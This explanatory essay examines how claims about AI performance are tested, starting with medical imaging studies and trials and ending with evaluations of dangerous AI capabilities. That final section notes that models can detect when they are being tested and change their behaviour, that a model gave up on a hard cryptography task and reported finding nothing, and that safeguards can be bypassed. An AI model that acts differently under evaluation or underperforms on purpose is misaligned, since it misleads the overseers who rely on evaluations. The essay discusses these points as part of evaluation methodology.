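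To compare algorithms without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy woman, counting ties as half. The example has 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.89, so the algorithm ranks about 8,840 of the pairs correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) also reports an AUC of 0.89, for a model that detects prostate cancer, tested on data from outside its development set.

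A high AUC can be misleading because it includes performance at thresholds that no clinic would use. In the example, about three-quarters of the area comes from thresholds that would recall more than 30% of healthy women.

Comparing AUCs can also make a doctor look worse than an equally good algorithm. Suppose a doctor who answers only yes or no finds 8 of the 10 cancers and recalls 99 healthy women, as the algorithm does at its middle threshold. Drawing straight lines through that single point gives an AUC of (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. The algorithm appears to be ahead by 0.04, although a clinic would get the same results from either. Researchers reduce this problem by asking doctors to rate their suspicion on a scale, but doctors who use only a few steps of the scale still lose some area.

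### What extra cancers do to the test

If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a study needs about 10,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers. Few radiologists have time to read that many, so researchers usually enrich the set with extra cancer cases. In ordinary screening, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is correct in 7% of recalls. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a set of 1,000 mammograms that includes 250 cancers, the reader finds 200 cancers and recalls 75 healthy women, so 73% of the recalls are correct.

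Sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a set with extra cancers only if the reader judges each image as before. An algorithm with a fixed threshold does, but a radiologist who expects many cancers may well recall women whose mammograms would seem acceptable on a normal working day. The readers in the ultrasound study knew that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many. They also knew that no patient would suffer if they missed one.

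The choice of the algorithm's threshold can also bias the comparison, because researchers who choose it after seeing the enriched set can pick whichever value makes the algorithm look best. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* avoided this by using a threshold that an earlier study had matched to the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

The choice of healthy cases matters as much as the number of cancers. In the ultrasound study, 535 of the 1,024 breasts had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy but turned out to be benign. Both the radiologists and the algorithm would probably have raised fewer false alarms among typical patients. The study is therefore a good test of the ability to tell harmless lumps from dangerous ones, but a weaker guide to how often the radiologists or the algorithm would be wrong in an ordinary clinic.

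### Diabetic eye disease, 2016

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained at Google on 128,175 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye damage serious enough for referral to a specialist. The larger of two test sets was a random sample of 9,963 photographs from US screening sites, with no extra cases of disease added. On this set, the AUC was 0.991, and at a threshold suited to screening, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity 93.4%. The results on the other set, 1,748 photographs from French hospitals, were almost as good.

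The study compared the algorithm with eight ophthalmologists on the US photographs and used the majority vote of the same eight as the reference standard. This gave the doctors an advantage, because each one's vote counted towards the reference standard. The algorithm, meanwhile, could never get credit for being right when most of the doctors were wrong. The study could therefore show that the algorithm reproduced the panel's judgement very well, but not that it was better than the panel at detecting disease.

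The panel's single answer for each photograph also hid disagreement among the doctors. For photographs where the majority thought the patient needed a referral, an average of 77.7% of the doctors agreed, and all of them agreed on only 19.6% of these photographs. Google had chosen these doctors because they were especially consistent with their own earlier grades, so a typical group might have disagreed more.

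The headline figures excluded 1,158 photographs that were not fully gradable. Referring such patients is usually the sensible choice for a clinic. When Gulshan and colleagues counted poor-quality photographs as needing a referral, specificity at the screening threshold fell to 84.0%. They acknowledged these limits and recommended testing the algorithm against a reference standard set by experts who had not helped to develop it. The first such system approved in the US, made by another company, had to go through a trial in clinics.

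### Pneumonia, 2017

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, made a stronger claim, that their algorithm could detect pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Four Stanford radiologists and the algorithm labelled the same 420 chest X-rays. The measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. One of them scored 0.442, so even on the study's own measure CheXNet was better than the average of four radiologists, but not better than the best of them.

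No laboratory test established which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each reader with each of the other four in turn, treating the other's labels as correct, and averaged the results. A radiologist's score was therefore the average of three comparisons with colleagues and one with CheXNet. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever one is the reference, so the published averages reveal how well the radiologists agreed with one another. If r is their average F1 score against each other, then

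(3r + 0.435) / 4 = 0.387

which gives r = 0.371. The radiologists agreed with CheXNet more than they agreed among themselves. A system trained on the findings of many radiologists would be expected to do well on such a test, because its answers tend towards the typical opinion, and a typical opinion agrees fairly well with everyone's. It could do this without being any better at detecting pneumonia.

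The training labels were another weakness. They came from software that extracted the names of diseases from radiologists' written reports. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through the images and found many labels that didn't match what he saw. The 420 test images had new labels, so this problem affected what CheXNet learned more than how the researchers scored it.

The algorithm and the doctors each saw one frontal X-ray and no medical history, which is less information than doctors normally use. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and that radiologists do worse without the patient's history. A vague shadow is much more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has had a fever and cough. The result therefore applies to reading isolated images, which is only part of diagnosing the disease.

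A more serious worry was that such algorithms might rely on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained similar networks on X-rays from different hospitals. A network correctly identified an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers technicians place in the picture. About 34% of the patients at one hospital had pneumonia, and about 1% at another. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third.

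A network can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. One of the images that Rajpurkar and colleagues chose to illustrate CheXNet's success shows both a collapsed lung and a tube. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network of this kind had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without one, which are the cases that most need a diagnosis.

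### Mammography, 2020

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues avoided several of these problems. Their reference standard was whether a biopsy had confirmed cancer during follow-up, which lasted 39 months in Britain and 27 in the United States. They compared Google's algorithm with the original screening decisions for 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women. They also ran a reader study in which six US radiologists interpreted 500 cases, a quarter of them with cancer.

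In the US, the algorithm reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. In Britain, where two people read each mammogram, the reductions relative to the first reader were only 1.2 and 2.7 points. In the reader study, the algorithm outperformed all six radiologists, with an AUC of 0.740 against their average of 0.625. This result is much closer to a superhuman claim than CheXNet's, but six radiologists are a small sample for estimating how well the best in the profession perform, and the set was heavily enriched. Nearly all the images also came from one manufacturer's equipment.

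The main dispute was about what Google withheld. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) complained that other scientists could not repeat the work without the code. Google's paper also left out important training settings, including the learning rate (how much the network adjusts after each batch of examples) for two of the network's three parts. Google had argued that the code depended too heavily on its internal systems to be released. Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied that Google could have published it anyway. If privacy rules prevented Google from sharing the images, they added, it could at least have released the algorithm's predictions alongside the correct answers. They argued that withholding so much turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

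McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, agreed that transparency was important and published more technical details in an addendum. They defended not releasing the data, arguing that wide release changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients and that large sets of medical images with cancer outcomes are rarely public.

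The privacy argument is reasonable for the mammograms but much weaker for the code, which contains no patient data. However, the critics did not show that the results were wrong, and outsiders need only run the finished algorithm on new images to check how well it works, without repeating the training. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) provides packaged algorithms that a hospital can run on its own mammograms, public or private.

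*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* later tested version 1.2 of Google's system on a much larger set of new images, 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. For every 1,000 women, it would have found about 1.8 more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms. It also identified a quarter of the interval cancers, which is good evidence that it could detect some tumours that radiologists had missed.

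This makes it much less likely that the 2020 result was an accident of the original data. But when the researchers ran the system in the background at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. After such a shift, an algorithm can still rank women well but recall far too many or too few of them.

### Three reviews of the evidence

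Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*, found 82 suitable studies. Only 25 had tested an algorithm on images from outside the source of its training data, and only 14 of those had compared it with doctors on the same images. In these 14 studies, the algorithms had an average sensitivity of 87.0% and specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the doctors. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The best-designed comparisons suggested that the algorithms were about as good as the doctors in those studies, who were not necessarily the best available.

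*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) reviewed the design and reporting of 81 non-randomised studies. The median human comparison group had four experts. Only nine studies had collected their data prospectively, and only six had tested the algorithm in a real clinic. The code was unavailable for 93% of the studies, so Google's decision to withhold its code was normal for the field. Even so, 61 of the 81 abstracts said that the algorithm had performed at least as well as clinicians.

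The review by Freeman and colleagues (2021), *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, is the most striking of the three because the results depended so heavily on the type of study:

| Type of comparison | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening decisions (three studies) | 79,910 | 34 of 36 algorithms less accurate than a single radiologist |
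| Radiologists reading a test set in a laboratory (five studies) | 1,086 | All five algorithms more accurate than a single radiologist |

Almost half the women in the laboratory studies had cancer, compared with about 2% in the larger group. The contrast in results is strong evidence against taking laboratory results at face value, but it probably exaggerates the effect of study design, because most of the 36 algorithms were entries in one open competition and many may have been weaker. None of the studies had measured an algorithm's accuracy in everyday screening. Randomised trials such as Sweden's MASAI later began to address this.

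Algorithms have done better in later comparisons with routine decisions. In the Norwegian study, when researchers set the threshold to match the first radiologist's specificity of 97.6%, the algorithm's sensitivity was 68.3% and the radiologist's was 68.6%. Together with the British results, this is fairly good evidence that the better mammography systems can now match or exceed a single screening radiologist, but much weaker evidence that they can beat the best radiologists or two radiologists working together.

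### General AI models, 2025 and 2026

All these algorithms specialised in a narrow range of diseases. General AI models, which people also use to write emails and computer programs, can now interpret scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases, each with one X-ray, CT or MRI image. Blinded experts gave a full point for the correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. In November 2025 the same group tested a sixth model and reported the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

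| Reader | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| OpenAI o3 | 4 August 2025 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 August 2025 | 29% |
| Grok-4 | 6 August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 August 2025 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 12 August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Reported 20 November 2025 | 51% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro's lead over the trainees is three cases out of 50. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for its score is roughly 38% to 64%, so the claim in the title is plausible but uncertain. Three further runs, with the model set to reason for longer, averaged 57%. They strengthen the claim a little, but repeating the same 50 cases cannot show how the model would do on others. The gap between the model and the radiologists is too large to be due to chance.

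However, the selection of cases probably helped the radiologists. Two radiologists chose the images and kept only those with a single, unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. This would have excluded cases that specialists can't solve from an image, even if a machine might have solved them.

A second version of the test appeared in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers now had to state their confidence in each diagnosis. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number of points, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who was always fully confident would have needed to get about 75% of the cases right to match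 the radiologists, and 69% to match the model.

On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and was nearly level with the radiologists. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the test penalises confident mistakes, much as a comparison of mammography algorithms depends on the threshold. A penalty seems right for medicine, because a confident wrong answer can stop a doctor from looking further. The researchers found that several models would have scored much higher if they had said "I don't know" more often.

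## Trials in clinics and screening programmes

A reader study uses stored images that somebody has already selected. In a prospective trial, researchers write down what they will measure and what result would count as success before they enrol patients. The clinic's own staff take the pictures on the clinic's equipment, and some come out blurred. If the trial runs long enough, researchers can also count outcomes that matter to patients, such as cancers that screening missed.

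### A fixed pass mark for an eye test

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training.

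The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company, so safeguards against bias were important. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and denied the company access to the system and the results until the data were final. The reference standard came from an independent reading centre in Wisconsin. Its certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three of its readers graded them without seeing the AI's output.

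| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The system's observed results exceeded its targets, as the abstract reports. But the statistical test only had to rule out the lower levels, and the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. With 198 diseased patients in the analysis, the system would have needed an observed sensitivity of about 90% to show with the same confidence that its true sensitivity was above 85%.

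The trial cleared the lower level comfortably. Forty patients had no complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, with a confidence interval still entirely above 75%.

An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Some of the drop to 87% probably came from poorer photographs and more typical patients, but the trial also used a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same flat pictures that the algorithm analysed, whereas the Wisconsin pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina and could show swelling that is not visible in a flat picture.

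No doctor examined the 900 patients for comparison, so the trial has no human baseline. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye with a hand-held lens found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading scale. By those figures, the system appears at least competitive with specialists, but the figures come from other patients and vary widely, which makes them a poor basis for a superhuman claim. The FDA did not need such a claim, because it was judging whether the system was good enough to decide who should see a specialist.

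For screening, a machine can be worse than a specialist and still be very useful. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. If a perfect specialist sees only half of 100 people with diabetic eye disease, 50 are diagnosed. A machine with 87% sensitivity that tests all 100 during routine appointments finds 87. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, that gives this argument some support. In the trial, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

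### Poor light and slow connections in Thailand

Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google installed its eye-screening system in eleven Thai clinics, hoping to give patients results on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched the nurses at work and interviewed them.

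In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Under the rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared causing unnecessary trips. The software ran on remote computers, so clinics had to upload each image over their internet connection. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 patients instead of 200.

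The study by Beede and colleagues is good evidence that accuracy on clear pictures is a poor guide to how many patients will get a useful answer. Refusing to grade a blurred picture is a sensible precaution against a wrong diagnosis, but the patient still goes undiagnosed. Beede and colleagues did not measure how often the system's answers were right, so their study provides no evidence that the algorithm had become less accurate.

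Photography was also a problem in the IDx-DR trial, where only about 65% of patients got through it on the first attempt. Staff could make up to three attempts, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. After these attempts, the system gave a result for 96% of the patients who had a reading-centre grade.

A later and larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had more encouraging results. It covered 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked every image, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study compared the system directly with doctors under working conditions, though the doctors read the same photographs and did not examine the patients.

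### MASAI

Most European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could safely replace some of this reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI support, and later excluded 19 of them.

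In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. This is a better measure than the number of cancers that screening finds, because a programme can raise that number by detecting tumours that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reported the final results. The workload figure comes from an earlier analysis, *Screening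 performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The group's interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate under double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

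### Why "no worse" became "12% fewer"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI support would count as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, and it did. To show that AI support reduced interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1, but it extended well above that.

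The numbers of cancers explain why. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A standard approximation for the confidence interval of such a ratio is

0.88 × e^(±1.96 √(1/82 + 1/93))

which gives the published range of 0.65 to 1.18. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 41% of the time. For a 12% difference to exclude chance, the trial would have needed more than half a million women.

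By the same approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20, and the trial would have failed on its main outcome. Choosing 20% also involves a value judgement, because it means accepting the risk of up to 19 additional interval cancers among the 53,043 women in return for less work for radiologists.

News reports mostly left this out. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Catch More Hard-to-Detect Breast Cancers, Clinical Trial Shows* (2026), written for the public, announced a 12% reduction. A week later, the agency's report for professionals, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), gave the correct conclusion in its title. *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, also led with the reduction. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss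 the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, went further, claiming "significant decreases" in interval cancers, which is wrong if "significant" has its statistical meaning.

The 12% reduction is still the trial's best single estimate, and a real reduction is more likely than a real increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59. Gommers and colleagues rightly present that comparison as descriptive only, because its confidence interval also includes no difference.

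The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Hernstrom and colleagues reported that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so the calculation is

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) followed. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers rather than from the fall in interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, in which case the women benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, so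 most are less likely to have been harmless, but finding out will take longer follow-up.

### Who makes the decision

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. The trial certified the combined performance of Swedish radiologists, one program and a rule for dividing the work between them. It can't show how the program would have performed alone. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

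A team's result may not hold for a different team. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI has no second reading to replace. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes research at Johns Hopkins in which an AI tool made no significant difference to cancer detection or recalls. Differences between the AI products could also explain the contrast with MASAI, but a US hospital shouldn't assume that it will get MASAI's results.

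Other trials have given AI a larger role. In AITIC, a Spanish trial, no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classified as low risk, which counted as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000.

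The researchers applied both methods to the same mammograms, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. This makes the comparison of detection rates precise, because differences between two groups of women can't distort it. The design also protected the patients, since two radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI had cleared. But because the trial had only one group of women, it couldn't compare later outcomes between groups, as MASAI did.

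*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which British researchers used AI to look for cancers in mammograms that human readers had already cleared. A panel of senior readers then decided whether to recall the woman.

| Trial | What the AI could decide | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer the patient | Diagnosis and treatment after referral |
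| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram | Every recall and every all-clear |
| AITIC | That a low-risk mammogram was normal | Every recall |
| GEMINI | That a cleared mammogram needed another look | Every recall and every all-clear |

IDx-DR and the AI in AITIC could clear a patient unsupervised, but a doctor had to agree before any treatment. A false all-clear is more dangerous to the patient than a false alarm, because a specialist will soon correct the alarm, while nobody may notice a missed case until the patient has symptoms. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability for the system's results. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason not to overstate its accuracy.

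Researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports replacing radiologists with AI in mammography. In 2023 a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD found that AI alone was on a par with two radiologists, and its senior author, Fredrik Strand, said it was safe to say that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to support AI as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist "has not been produced". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because replacing one of two readings is a much smaller step than removing radiologists from the process, and in ScreenTrustCAD radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases before any woman was recalled. The review is right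 about autonomous replacement, since no trial has yet randomly assigned women to screening by AI alone and then counted their interval cancers.

Large studies without random assignment can't easily substitute for randomised trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study in which an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used the AI system to read it. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.7 in the other. But they chose when to use the system, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but random assignment would also have helped balance unknown ones.

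### Certificates that grow old

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported its main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, almost five years later. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts that the first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The full trial found a significant difference in 2025, and the interval cancer results followed a year later.

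All this evidence concerns Transpara version 1.7.0, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes. A delay between testing a version and reporting the results is hard to avoid, because counting the cancers that appear within two years of screening takes at least two years. Meanwhile the technology improves quickly, as the rise in RadLE scores between August and November 2025 showed.

A manufacturer that improves its software can test the new version on stored images from an earlier trial, which is cheaper than running another trial. The maker of IDx-DR did this for version 2.3, using images from its 2017 trial. The new version replaced the part of the program that judges picture quality. The FDA's summary, hosted by Innolitics, gives its sensitivity as 87.7%, against 87.4% for the old version, and its specificity as 90.1%, against 89.5%. The new version gave a result for slightly fewer patients, 95.2%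 instead of 96.4%. The FDA cleared it in June 2022 after a 269-day review.

This test was sensible for a modest change but weaker than the original. In a clinic, the quality check determines which pictures the staff retake, and stored images can't show what the staff would have done after a different warning. The company tested this separately, with inexperienced operators in a simulated clinic. The images also no longer provided the blind test they had in 2017, when an outside firm kept them from the company. Each time another version passes on the same images, it becomes more likely that developers have fitted the software to them, even unintentionally.

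Most updates improve the software, so an old certificate may well understate what the current version can do. But even a better program can do harm if its threshold no longer suits the clinic. FDA rules for eye-screening software require manufacturers to state in advance how large a change would need a new submission. After an update, a screening programme can see within weeks whether it is recalling too many women, but it needs about two years to learn whether it is missing more cancers.

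## Certifying dangerous abilities: cyberattack, biology and AI research

IBM, DeepMind and the makers of mammography software all wanted people to believe their machines were good, so the main risk in judging them was accepting a false claim. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking codes or helping a novice produce a virus, missing a real ability is usually the worse mistake. A company that wrongly concludes its model can't do such things may offer it to millions of people without suitable safeguards.

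A developer may also have reason to want a low score, because a high one may oblige it to delay a release or pay for extra protections. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) mention in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. With a less sensitive trial, the company might have avoided those rules. But a high score can also help a developer, since finding a flaw that human experts had missed is good publicity. A company may therefore want its model to look capable to customers but harmless to regulators.

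False alarms also do harm. If a company restricts a model that poses no real danger, vaccine researchers may lose a useful assistant. But a tester who requires as much proof as a chess federation will miss many dangerous abilities while evidence is still accumulating.

### Why a failed test proves little

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model failed with those instructions, those tools and that number of attempts. The search for weaknesses in Go programs had the same problem, because an attack could fail simply because the attacker was weak.

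Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) contains an example of poor elicitation. A researcher asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. (Cryptographers study weakened versions to estimate the full version's safety margin.) The model at first treated the task as impossible and reported that it had found nothing. The researcher replied that models tend not to try when they think a problem can't be solved. Over the following days the model looked for easy results and asked to switch to a different target, and each time the researcher told it to continue with the hard problem. It eventually found a method at least 200 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use in practice.

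Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model lacked this ability. Those runs failed mostly for lack of persistence, since the researcher's messages contained almost no cryptography.

Refusals cause a similar problem. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out biological work on a computer, instead corrects its scores for refusals and marks a result as unreliable if the model refused at least half the time. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but it understates what someone could get by getting around the model's safeguards.

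The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model produces a working attack once in 100 tries, and the tries are independent. A tester who runs it ten times, as the makers of *ABC-Bench* do for each task, will see no success with probability

0.99¹⁰ = 0.90

and will probably conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and if a computer can recognise a working attack, the 299 failures cost only time and money.

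Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A negative result is therefore informative only if the testers made a serious effort and disclosed how much they spent, which tools they supplied and whether they switched off the safeguards.

### A code-breaking result that anyone could check

A working cyberattack can serve as its own certification, much as a formal proof can. The clearest recent case is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people verify who sent a message. An international team of cryptographers had designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the AI model Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.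 The researcher supervising the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mainly helped it keep its work organised.

Anthropic released a program that breaks a smaller version of HAWK published by its designers as a challenge. Anyone can generate a new key and test whether the program forges a signature that the official software accepts. The Hacker News (2026) found no independent reproduction when it first reviewed the result. It also reported that the larger versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack. The claim about those versions depends on mathematical argument instead of a demonstration.

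The response from HAWK's designers is excellent evidence that the attack is real, because they were well placed to judge that argument and had every reason to look for a mistake in it. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. They confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, because the obvious repairs would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

The attack on HAWK is weaker evidence that the model was superhuman. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes two cryptographers who knew the problem well. Daan van Gent had already made progress towards such an attack with a colleague, and thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that finding the right direction was the harder part. A person reached similar results later the same week. But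 several groups of specialists had come close without finding the last step, and the model found it under the supervision of someone outside the field.

Whether a model outperforms the best cryptographer matters less for safety than a comparison with the best player would in chess. A model that only equals a good specialist could still be dangerous if it gives anyone with $100,000 access to that specialist's skill.

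The AES result was much harder to check because the attack is too slow to run in full. Anthropic's researchers had to test parts of it and work through the rest of the argument. The model produced the idea within a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Running an attack can confirm that it works, but only if the attack is fast enough. That includes the attacks that pose the most immediate danger, which nobody should publish.

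### A discovery that outsiders can't check

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

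The secrecy is easy to defend, because a published attack on cryptography in everyday use could help criminals and hostile governments. But it denies outsiders the kind of evidence that made the HAWK result so convincing, so they have to rely mainly on governments.

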